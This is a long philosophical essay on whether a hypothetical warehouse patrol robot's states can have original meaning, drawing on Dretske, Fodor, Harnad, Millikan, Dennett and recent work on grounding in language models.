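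Stampe suggested that only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine what a state is about. In good light, at a distance of a few metres, the patrol robot can tell a mannequin from a person, so its alarm state would not be about mannequins. But which conditions are good depends on what the state is supposed to be about. In Cohen's example, a microscope is no use for deciding whether there is an aardvark in the room but is essential for deciding whether there is a paramecium. We would have to know that the alarm state is about people before we could say which conditions show this.

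Dretske's own solution was to divide a signal's history into two periods. During learning, special care ensures that the signal occurs only when it carries the right information, and this fixes its content. After learning, the signal can occur without that information, in which case it is false. Critics object that learning has no clear end. This objection is stronger for children than for the trained version of the patrol robot, whose learning ended when the engineers fixed the network's settings.

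Fodor raises another difficulty for the trained version. If a fox had turned up just before the end of a person's training with dogs, it would have set off the symbol too, so the person might equally have learned "fox or dog". Similarly, a mannequin on the last simulated night would probably have set off the robot's alarm pattern. A defender of Dretske could reply that the robot would have received no reward for responding to the mannequin, and that the learning procedure would then have adjusted its settings to make that response less likely. This reply relies on what the training was for as well as on what happened during it, and Dretske's later theory of learned functions takes a similar approach.

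Cohen reports a different objection from the philosopher Barry Loewer. A child can learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, and the word will still mean the animal. It should mean pictures of aardvarks if the learning-period account is right. The trained version of the robot was trained only on simulated figures, not real people. If its learning period fixed the content of its alarm pattern, the pattern would be about simulated figures, and every alarm in the real warehouse would be false.

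### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer doesn't depend on normal conditions or on a learning period. He noticed that mistakes seem to depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. In his 1990 version, which Cohen sets out, a mental symbol means "intruder" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that intruders cause the symbol.
2. Intruders have actually caused it on some occasions.
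3. If anything else causes it, that link depends on the link with intruders. It would not exist if intruders didn't cause the symbol, but intruders would go on causing the symbol without it.

The laws in question hold only when other things are equal, so an intruder who walks past an unplugged robot is not a counterexample.

Fodor's theory seems to give the right result for the patrol robot, which is that the alarm state means "intruder" and a mannequin produces a false alarm. Mannequins set off the alarm state only because they look like people, so if people did not set it off, mannequins would not either. But if the engineers fitted a heat sensor that stopped cold figures from setting off the alarm, intruders would still do so. The mannequin link therefore depends on the intruder link, and not the other way round. In Fodor's theory, this dependence determines what the state means regardless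 of how often each link operates, so the result holds even though most of the alarms come from mannequins.

Fodor adds that the dependence has to hold at a single time, regardless of which link arose first. Without this requirement, his theory would wrongly imply that when a dog learns to salivate at a bell, its saliva means food, since the bell has this effect only because food had it first.

That restriction causes trouble for the robot. If the engineers fitted the heat sensor the wrong way round, it would block the alarm for warm bodies and let it through for cold ones. Mannequins would still set off the alarm but intruders would not, so the link with mannequins would survive without the link with intruders. The robot's makers would probably never have built a detector that responded to mannequins if it had not responded to people, but Fodor can't use this as a reply because it concerns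 the robot's history and its makers' intentions.

Whether the reversed sensor refutes the theory depends on how we imagine intruders losing their power to set off the alarm. If a programmer deletes the part of the software that recognises human outlines, mannequins lose that power too. Cohen says that the counterexamples to Fodor are often extremely hard to assess, because it is unclear how to understand claims about what would happen if a law did not hold. Fodor sometimes suggested treating the dependence as a basic fact that need not be explained by such claims, but this makes it even harder to find out whether the patrol robot's states have this dependence.

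Both links in the robot seem to depend on the software's response to a human outline in the camera picture, a difficulty Fodor himself discussed. If a certain kind of picture did not cause the alarm, intruders would not cause it either. But if intruders started disguising themselves as boxes, they would stop causing the alarm, while the same kind of picture would still cause it. By Fodor's conditions, the alarm state is then about a picture in the robot's own camera and not about anyone in the warehouse. However, many different pictures can set off the alarm, and no single one is essential. This does not establish that the state means "intruder", because there may then be no basic link on which all the others depend, and the theory would give the state no meaning.

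Dretske's 1981 theory has a similar weakness. He took a signal's content to be the most specific information it carries. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and therefore that someone is pressing the button, but its content is only that the bell is ringing. By the same rule, the content of the alarm state would seem to be only that the camera has a certain kind of picture.

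Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who wrote the Stanford entry, object that brain events can have causes unrelated to what they mean. A microelectrode in the right place could make someone think of a dog, and its ability to do this doesn't depend on dogs. Similarly, an engineer with a laptop could put the patrol robot into its alarm state directly, even if no intruder could trigger that state. The third condition would then fail for nearly every state of any brain or robot.

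They also think that Fodor has the explanation backwards. A mannequin makes the human guard think "intruder" because she takes it for an intruder, and she can do that only because her thought already means "intruder". If so, the dependence results from meaning and can't be its source. This seems to me the most serious objection to the theory. It matters especially for the robot, because we have no independent reason to think that the robot takes one thing for another.

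Fodor claimed only that his conditions are enough for meaning, so a state that failed them might still get its meaning in another way. The paper *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* replies that we must ask whether the relevant laws show this dependence in actual cases, not just imagine cases that satisfy the conditions. Even if Fodor is right about the limits of his claim, his theory supports giving the alarm state a meaning only if the robot satisfies the conditions, and the camera and the laptop both suggest that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on any way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes without already relying on meaning.

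### Harnad's dictionary and the zebra

So far, the alarm state has been a single signal with a single supposed meaning. But the word "intruder" belongs to a language, and part of understanding it is knowing how it combines with other words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a whole system of such symbols could have meanings of its own, beyond those people read into it.

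Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more words the learner doesn't understand. The learner might still succeed, with difficulty, by relying on a first language and experience of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient languages. Learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary would be impossible. Harnad thinks that a program consisting only of rules for symbols is in the first-language learner's position, and the symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could get meaning from something other than more symbols.

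Many supporters of such programs thought that it would be enough to attach a camera. Harnad answers that this underestimates the problem, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the work. He proposes building up meaning from the senses in stages:

- The system forms copies of what reaches its sensors. By comparing two copies, it can tell whether two things look alike, but not what either of them is.
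- It learns which features reliably separate the members of a category from other things it might confuse them with. A neural network could do this by trial and error with feedback. The system can then attach a name such as "horse" to whatever has those features.
- It combines the names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" both have sensory categories behind them, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

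Harnad doesn't think the first two stages are enough. A copy of this kind doesn't mean an object any more than a camera image does, and producing a name whenever a horse appears is not yet stating that it is a horse. Names begin to have meaning only when they combine systematically. In the patrol robot, "person" and "badge" could be basic names, and "intruder" could mean a person without a badge after closing time. A robot that had learned the basic categories could then recognise its first intruder from the description alone.

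None of the three versions clearly has all of this. The rule version can combine "person" with "no badge", but the programmers decided which value from the image software each rule would read. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) makes this criticism of Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s. Shakey had sensors, modelled its surroundings and carried out plans, but its programmers had worked out how its symbols related to things. The trained version has learned to tell people with badges from people without them, but it has no names to combine. The language version can combine words freely, but it learned many of them from text.

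Harnad's proposal also doesn't solve the mannequin problem. The features a system learns only have to distinguish members of a category from the similar things it has met so far. If the robot has never met a mannequin, the features it uses for "person" may fit a mannequin just as well. Harnad would expect feedback to correct this, and it might. If the robot were penalized when the guard found a mannequin, it could learn to look for movement or warmth. But it would be the guard who decided that the robot had made a mistake. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) describes a castaway who must learn by trial and error which mushrooms are safe to eat. The wrong mushroom makes the castaway ill whether or not anyone else judges it a mistake. Nothing comparable happens to the patrol robot when it blocks the door for a mannequin.

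### Text without senses

Harnad argued in a 1990 footnote that adding everything ever written in Chinese to the dictionary would make the learner's task no easier. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, are now close to a test of this claim. Harnad admits that their abilities surprise him and that nobody fully understands how they can do so much, but he still denies that a text-only model understands anything.

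Harnad argues that people can learn a word either directly, by dealing with the things it names, or indirectly, from a definition. A definition helps only those who already know the words in it, so people must learn some words directly. Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words, chosen in the right way, are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, although he warns against assuming that a child needs only those 1,000. A text-only model has learned no words directly, so he concludes that it can't learn any from definitions either. People can still learn a new word from the model's definition, as they can from a dictionary, because they already know other words from experience.

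*Language Writ Large* contrasts two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if nobody can tell it from a person. A chatbot has to match people only in conversation, while a robot also has to match how people interact with the things they talk about. Harnad accepts Searle's argument against the chatbot but not against the robot. Searle can do everything a program does by following its rules himself, but he can't do what a camera does by following rules, because sensing is a physical process, not a calculation.

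Harnad's argument is a weaker defence of the patrol robot than it looks. Searle's man in the cabin leaves the camera in place and takes over only the calculation that comes after it. Harnad is right that the man would not be doing all of the robot's work, but it remains to be shown that the part he leaves out makes the difference between understanding and not understanding.

Some writers reject Harnad's conclusion even for text-only models. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that these models ground the meanings of their words and really understand them, rather than simulating understanding. The dictionary argument does show that definitions alone can't determine what words refer to, because a circle of definitions fits more than one set of things. But it doesn't show that sensory experience has to come before the definitions. A person who memorised the Chinese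 dictionary and then moved to Beijing would probably learn the language faster as a result.

The language version of the patrol robot is in a similar position. If its camera lets it pick out people, badges and doors, there is no obvious reason why the definitions it learned earlier should remain useless. By Harnad's standards, though, what the robot can tell apart in the warehouse would have to govern how it uses the word "intruder", rather than just serve as extra input. If it reported a mannequin as an intruder, for example, it would have to withdraw the report on finding that the figure was cold and motionless.

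### What the camera leaves open

Sensors resolve one difficulty that programs face. The list of rules would run equally well in a parcel depot, but the patrol robot's cameras and image software connect the rules to human-shaped things. This excludes many interpretations, including Searle's examples of chess moves and stock market predictions.

But sensors alone don't explain how a robot's state could mean "intruder". Suppose a mannequin factory buys an identical robot, with the same settings, to stop thieves from wheeling its products out at night. A person or a mannequin is as likely to set off the alarm as before. In the factory, an alarm set off by a mannequin near the exit is correct, and one set off by the cleaner is false. The cameras work the same way in both buildings, so they can't explain why an alarm is correct in one and false in the other. The obvious difference is what each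 owner bought the robot to do.

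## Whether a purpose given by designers can become the robot's own

Teleosemantic theories, named from the Greek word for an end or goal, hold that what a state is about depends on what it is for. They can explain the difference between the warehouse and the mannequin factory. The warehouse's alarm state is for detecting intruders, even if it usually fails to do so. An alarm triggered by a mannequin is therefore an error, even in a month when mannequins cause most of the alarms. These theories keep the causal links that sensors provide and use purpose to explain why the state doesn't simply mean "intruder or mannequin", which is known as the disjunction problem.

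But the robot's purposes seem to belong to the people who made and bought it. A doorstop is for holding doors open, but that purpose comes from the people who make and use it. If the alarm state is about intruders only because the owner wants to catch them, its intentionality is derived, like an exit sign's. To give the robot original intentionality, a purpose theory needs a kind of purpose that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Biology seems to offer one, because hearts are for pumping blood even if nobody ever wanted them to.

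### Millikan's proper functions

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out this idea in a 1984 book. She calls what a thing is supposed to do its proper function. In simplified form, a thing has the proper function of doing F if:

1. It is a copy, directly or through intermediate steps, of earlier things.
2. Some of those earlier things did F.
3. Their doing F helps to explain why they were copied, and so why this one exists.

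Hearts still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts. The thumping sound they also made doesn't explain why there are still hearts. This history gives hearts the function of pumping blood, so even a diseased heart that can't pump has that function. A thing can also have a function that most examples of it never perform. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although nearly all of them fail to reach one.

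Millikan derives a state's content from its function by looking at whatever uses the state. When something small and dark crosses a frog's view, a signal in its brain makes the tongue shoot out. Frogs have kept this mechanism because it often fed them flies, which it could do only when there was a fly to catch. The signal therefore means something like "food there", and it is false when an experimenter throws a lead pellet. In the patrol robot, the wheels and the telephone link use the alarm state, and they can perform their function only if there is an intruder to hold and report.

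On Millikan's account, a newly invented gadget gets its function from its maker's intention, because the intention's own function is to bring something about and the maker builds the gadget to do that. Artefacts that people keep copying because of what earlier ones did also get their function from those earlier ones. Factories still make screwdrivers because past screwdrivers turned screws, so a new screwdriver gets the function of turning screws from its predecessors as well as from its maker.

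The first rule version ever built would have only the purpose that its programmers gave it. If the company copied the software into ten later models because it caught intruders, the alarm states in those models would meet Millikan's three conditions, even if everyone at the company forgot what the software was for. However, the copying depends on what buyers want, so it doesn't remove the objection that the purposes are theirs. This history could also give the robot the wrong function. If warehouses bought it mainly because insurers charge less for a building with a robot in it, the lower premiums would explain the copying, whether or not the alarm ever caught anyone.

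### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's best-known example of an artefact's purpose is an American soft-drink machine, which is much simpler than a robot. It contains a device designed to accept quarters (25-cent coins) and reject other objects. When the device accepts a coin, it goes into a state Dennett calls Q, which we could read as "this is a US quarter". Some worthless metal discs also put the device into Q, by the same laws of physics. We can call these cases mistakes only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

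Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't tell those minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The machine's job there is to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a worthless disc. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

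Dennett asks what the state means the first time the machine accepts a balboa. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect balboas, it is already correct to accept the first one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean "balboa" only once somebody has noticed what the machine can do and put it to work. He also imagines a counter on the machine that still shows the total from ten years of American coins. It is hard to see why that would make accepting the first balboa a mistake. Similarly, if a courier delivered a patrol robot to the mannequin factory by accident, its alarms would not be about thieves or mannequins there until someone gave it a job.

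Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says he chose a very simple device, a vending machine, so that nobody would claim there was a deep fact about which cases are errors. Fodor had told him that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett challenges him to say what makes people different. Suppose we take Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. Fodor thinks there must be a fact about whether Jones, on seeing one, wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is one of the local animals. Dennett thinks we should settle this, as with the vending machine, by looking at purposes and circumstances, and that where these favour neither answer there is no further fact.

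### The robot that protects a sleeper

Dennett's other robot would need far more independence. Suppose you want to experience the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Someone has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for over 400 years, and you can't count on your distant descendants to bother. You could put it in a fixed installation with plenty of sunlight and water, but the installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, with sensors to detect danger, and make it able to look for new sources of energy.

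You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for energy and work out when an alliance is worthwhile. To keep you alive, it will set itself smaller goals, some of which could take a century. To do all this it will need to monitor its own states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Another robot might even persuade yours to put some other project ahead of protecting you, a kind of design failure that a vending machine could not have.

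If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything. Dennett thinks that anyone who accepts this must say the same about people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that natural selection designed to carry genes into the future. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, just as the robot's goals can come to differ from yours. Dennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

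1. If a design process produced something to serve the interests of something else, its intentionality is derived.
2. Natural selection is a design process, and it produced us to serve the interests of our genes.
3. So our intentionality is derived.

Dennett accepts the conclusion. He thinks a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection. Someone who finds this absurd can reject premise 1, but that premise was the reason for denying that the capsule robot could have its own intentionality.

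Another reply is that natural selection has no intentions from which ours could derive. The exit sign gets its meaning from people who already have that meaning in mind, whereas genes have nothing in mind. Dennett agrees that selection represents nothing and has no foresight, but he says it still favours features for particular reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for their rhythm. In his 1993 reply he adds that engineers differ from selection only in degree, since some adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them.

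This answer shows that natural selection can give things functions, but not that it gives them borrowed meanings. The argument seems to use "derived" in two senses. The sign's meaning is derived because it depends on what people mean by the sign, whereas our intentionality is derived only in the sense that an earlier process explains how we came to have it. Intentionality that is derived in this second sense can still be original.

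The reply makes it harder to exclude robots, because if natural selection can design creatures with original intentionality, being designed doesn't rule it out. The relevant difference would have to be that engineers have intentions and natural selection doesn't. Sheepdogs give us reason to doubt that this difference is enough. Shepherds bred them for a purpose over generations, but when a dog sees a ewe break away from the flock, that purpose isn't what makes the dog's mental state about the ewe. The comparison is imperfect, because the first shepherds started with an animal that could already see sheep, while the robot's engineers started with metal and software. Still, a maker's purpose can explain why something exists without determining what its states are about.

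### Functions that come from learning

After his 1981 theory of information, Dretske distinguished functions that people assign to a thing from those it acquires through its own learning. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly becomes ill and then avoids the next one. Before the jay learned this, some state of its visual system already occurred when it saw a monarch. Because that state indicates monarchs, learning makes it cause the jay to turn away. From then on, the state has the function of indicating monarchs, although nobody assigned it that function. If the jay turns away from a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state misrepresents that butterfly as a monarch.

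Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality in this way but could not have it at the moment of its creation. However well the capsule robot's engineers foresaw the conditions it would meet, the states they built in would have only assigned functions. After some years of responding to its surroundings and changing as a result, the robot might also have functions of its own. By this standard, the trained version of the patrol robot could have such functions, but the rule version has none, because nothing that happens to it changes its rules.

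Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. The trained version's learning ended when the engineers stopped it, but it would be strange if meaning depended on that decision. If they had let the network keep learning in the warehouse, its alarm on a given night could have had the same cause and effects. On Dretske's 1981 theory, however, that alarm could not have been false, because the learning period would not have ended.

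A theory based on functions depends less on a sharp line between learning and later use. The jay's state has a function once it begins to control the bird's movements because of what it indicates, and it can be wrong the next day, even if the jay is still learning. Exactly when the function begins may be vague, but this is true of many functions. The panda's thumb, for example, was once an ordinary wrist bone, and nobody thinks there must have been a first panda for which it was a thumb.

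Dretske thought beliefs explain only behaviour that an animal has learned, so he accepted that his theory allowed no innate beliefs. Dennett asked why trial and error should count when it happens within one lifetime but not when it happens over generations. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to push the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske may be right that the cuckoo has no beliefs about its rivals. But if trial and error can give a state a function at all, Dennett seems right that it shouldn't matter whether the trials took place in one life or many. This matters for robots, because companies train a network once and then copy it. If functions can pass to later generations, every copy could have the same functions as the original.

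### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that has been a problem for theories like these ever since. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and moves into Davidson's house, where it appears to write philosophy. It seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English, and nobody can tell the difference.

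Davidson concluded that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, since it has never met anyone before, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds it makes. Theories based on selection or learning imply the same, because Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. They even imply that its heart isn't for pumping blood. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. If Swampman jumps out of the way of a lorry, it seems natural to say that it saw the lorry coming.

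Millikan accepts the result. She says her theory is meant to explain what function and meaning are in the actual world, much as chemistry explains what water is, and doesn't have to match what we would say about every imaginable case. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that history makes no difference to what a state does now. Dretske has a partial answer. The jay's present brain state can explain why it turned away at this particular moment, but its past explains why that brain state leads to turning away rather than eating. In Swampman's case, the only explanation for why a brain state leads to one action rather than another is that lightning happened to arrange it that way.

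The equivalent for a robot would be a faulty disk that filled itself with random numbers that happened to match the trained network's settings exactly. A robot with this disk would stop the cleaner just as the trained version does. According to the historical theories, though, its alarm at a mannequin would not be false, because the alarm would have no content. That distinction would not help an engineer who had to repair both robots. Ordinary copies of the trained version are different because their settings result from what worked in training.

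One way to avoid the result is to base functions on what a part does now to keep the whole system going. Swampman's heart would then have a function from its first beat. But this would do little to show that the alarm state's purpose is the patrol robot's own, since that state does nothing to keep the robot going, except perhaps by helping to keep it under contract.

### Rewards and raters

The trained version does have a history, but its engineers chose the reward that shaped it, so we can ask whether the learning was the robot's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, defend a positive answer to a similar question about language models. The journal version (2026) sets two conditions for a system's states to be about the world independently of human interpreters. The states must have suitable informational links to the world, and a history of selection must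 have given them the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that has learned only from text can meet the condition about links indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. For the condition about selection, they rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the model towards answers that this program scores highly. This process tends to preserve states that help to produce true answers. If the model later gives a false answer, it fails at something that its training selected it to do, which they count as misrepresentation.

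They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, had developed an internal record of the board. Keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the next legal move, so training may have selected the states that make up this record because they track the board.

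Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss an experiment that is closer to the trained version. In 2020, Hill and colleagues put a learning agent in a three-dimensional virtual world. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received the object's name, such as "dax". It then got a reward for carrying out instructions such as picking up a dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent came to represent the objects, at least within the virtual world. By the same reasoning, the trained version's alarm pattern should represent people without badges, because training preserved the pattern for helping to keep them in the building until the guard arrived.

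Those people were simulated, however, so the pattern may still be about simulated figures. On a theory of functions, this would change if the company kept and copied the settings because they catch real people. The pattern would then acquire a function that involves real people. The first alarm in the warehouse would be like the vending machine's first balboa, and its meaning would depend on why the settings were there.

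The language version may gain less from having a body. In a robot called SayCan, a language model divided spoken requests into steps, such as finding an apple and then picking it up. But the robot's successes and failures never changed the model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body did nothing to connect the model's words with the world. If the language version works the same way, blocking doors adds nothing to what it means by "intruder", although the word may already have content from the model's earlier training. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some states in these systems persist because they help the robot act successfully.

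A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also adjust simple automatic controllers until they work, and that a person judges the success in both cases. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a related criticism. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks of it, but a language model gets its reward from human raters, so Cojocariu argues that its connection to the world derives from theirs. This is somewhat persuasive, because a rater may reward a false answer that sounds convincing. But the trained version's points depended on who was still in the building, not on how anyone judged or interpreted its alarms.

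The engineers decided what would earn points, but not which pattern in the network would earn them, so the pattern's content can't be a meaning that they gave it. The case of the cleaner shows that the pattern's function can differ from the owner's purpose. The owner wants to catch people who have no right to be in the warehouse. The cleaner has a right to be there, so the alarm at 3 a.m. is false by the owner's purpose. But the alarm is correct by the function acquired in training, because training rewarded the network for holding anyone without a badge.

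Someone might object that this is only a badly chosen reward, and that the function still comes from the engineers. In one sense it does, just as the sheepdog's talents come from the shepherds who chose which dogs to breed. I think that is a reason to say the goal of catching people is not the robot's own, since nothing is at stake for the robot if they escape. But it doesn't follow that the pattern gets its content from the engineers. What the pattern is about is a separate question from who cares about it, and the historical theories give a better answer to the question about content.

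Even so, training may not settle the content precisely. Suppose the network learned to respond to dark clothing because everyone without a badge wore it in training. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the idea that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training. In training, the pattern correlated equally well with missing badges and dark clothing. Millikan's theory favours the missing badge, because detecting that earned the points. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, not food, and her approach would favour the clothing. If a man in a dark coat and a badge sets off the alarm, the alarm is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. Dennett would say that no fact decides between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière add in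 their blog post that a network's states may have contents that match no human concept. This indeterminacy is a weakness in the theories, but it arises with frogs too, so it isn't a reason to treat robots differently.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection has another limit, because it can settle what a state represents only in a system that already has an organised way of using its states. In the trained version, the engineers provided this organisation by connecting the network to the wheels, the loudspeaker and the telephone. This is no objection to learned functions, since the jay didn't make its own wings either, but it means reward alone can't explain how the robot came to have states with content.

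Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of this amounts to understanding. They note that cells in our visual system represent edges without understanding what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what such a connection to the world is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. For the trained version, it would explain how the alarm could be wrong about the person at the door even if nobody ever interpreted it, which neither the program nor the cameras could explain. But the trained version has no words, and it wouldn't need them to be wrong in this way, just as a jay can be wrong about a butterfly without having a word for one.

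## Whether predicting a robot by its goals shows that it has them

Theories based on selection or learning make the content of the alarm state depend on the robot's past. A guard who works with the robot can do her job without knowing about its past, by assuming that it wants to keep strangers in and knows where the exit is. If Dennett is right that a machine has beliefs and desires when we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it has them, the robot with the randomly filled disk would believe whatever the trained version believes, because the same predictions would work for both.

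### Three ways to predict the patrol robot

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Suppose the guard sees on her screen that the cleaner without a badge is walking towards the exit, and she wants to know what the robot will do next.

From the physical stance, she would work out the answer from the robot's physical make-up and the laws of physics. She would need to know the charge in every circuit and how the light was falling on the cleaner's overalls. Nobody could do this for a whole robot, but people take the physical stance towards simpler things, such as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the heat.

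From the design stance, she would ignore what the robot is made of and assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do. According to the manual for the rule version, a person without a badge after closing time triggers the alarm state, so she predicts that the robot will block the exit. People predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when a thing doesn't work as designed. Someone using it would have predicted that the Knightscope K5 would stay on its route and out of the fountain. To predict the skid, they would have had to think about its wheels and the loose brick.

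From the intentional stance, the guard would treat the robot as a rational agent. She would work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its surroundings and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires if its beliefs are true. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. So she would assume the robot believes that someone near the exit has no badge, but has no opinion about what is in that person's bucket. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as poor light that makes a mannequin look like a person. If she assumes the robot wants to keep people without badges inside, she would predict that it will block the exit.

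All three stances give the same answer, but some take more work than others. The design stance is about as easy to use as the intentional stance for the rule version, but much less helpful for the language version. A guard who knows that the model computes which text is likely to come next still has almost no idea whether the robot will let the cleaner out once she has explained about her badge. The guard would do better to ask what someone with the robot's orders would do.

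Dennett considers the intentional stance more than a convenience. He claims that being reliably predictable from that stance is all there is to having beliefs and desires, and that a system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

This seems to count too many things as having beliefs and goals. Dennett points out that we could say the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay where it is, as the lectern does. He excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no prediction that we couldn't have made without it. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

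### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He added that it is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

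McCarthy thought that no general definition could pick out beliefs directly from the states of every kind of machine. He proposed judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once. In condensed form, a set is better the more it meets these criteria:

1. It includes the obvious consequences of some of the beliefs in it.
2. It changes in a reasonable way and not too quickly, with new beliefs coming from old ones, from observation or from messages.
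3. It is as consistent as possible.
4. Some of the beliefs express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve them.
5. If the machine communicates, it believes what it asserts, unless lying serves one of its goals.
6. It sometimes includes beliefs about the machine itself, such as that it doesn't know how to do something.
7. It contains no more beliefs than we need to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

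The last criterion prevents us from ascribing beliefs to stones, and would do the same for the lectern. If several sets of beliefs are reasonably good, the machine believes only what they all include. McCarthy didn't expect to find very different sets that were equally good. He compared this to a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. But a simple robot's behaviour may be like a very short message, in that very different sets of beliefs could fit it equally well.

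McCarthy's own example is a thermostat. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on, or any understanding of the concept of being too cold. He maintained, partly to provoke people, that ascribing the three beliefs is legitimate, though he admitted that it is of little use because we understand thermostats well enough without it.

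Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was more useful to John McCarthy when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Similarly, if the rule-based patrol robot let a thief walk out, a technician could ask whether it had failed to notice him, thought he was wearing a badge, or thought the warehouse was still open. She would check a different part of its program for each possibility.

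It doesn't follow that the rule version has beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter test, the unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so we have no reason to add that it wants food. We would have a reason if it got food in many different ways, in situations that had nothing in common except that each offered a way to get it.

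The rule version fails this test because, apart from the robot's position, its alarm depends on only three yes-or-no values. A table with eight rows could replace the rules, and only one row would trigger the alarm.

Dennett accepts that a simple thermostat is a very poor example of a believer, but he thinks it differs from us only in degree. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are only barely about temperature. Engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. They could also make it buy its own fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and its states would become more specifically about heat and the room it controls. The rule version's list would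 run unchanged in a parcel depot, but the language version would respond to the parcels as parcels. Bennett and Dennett would probably agree that the language version is the better candidate for having beliefs, though Bennett would exclude the rule version altogether.

### What the Martians miss

An engineer who can trace every step of the rule version doesn't need the intentional stance to predict the robot, but a guard may. If having beliefs depended on how useful the stance is to someone, the robot would have beliefs for the guard but not for the engineer.

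The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection about people by imagining Martians who know so much physics that they can predict what we will do from the motions of our particles. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to a good engineer. If they never need to mention our beliefs, we seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures with limited intelligence, like ourselves.

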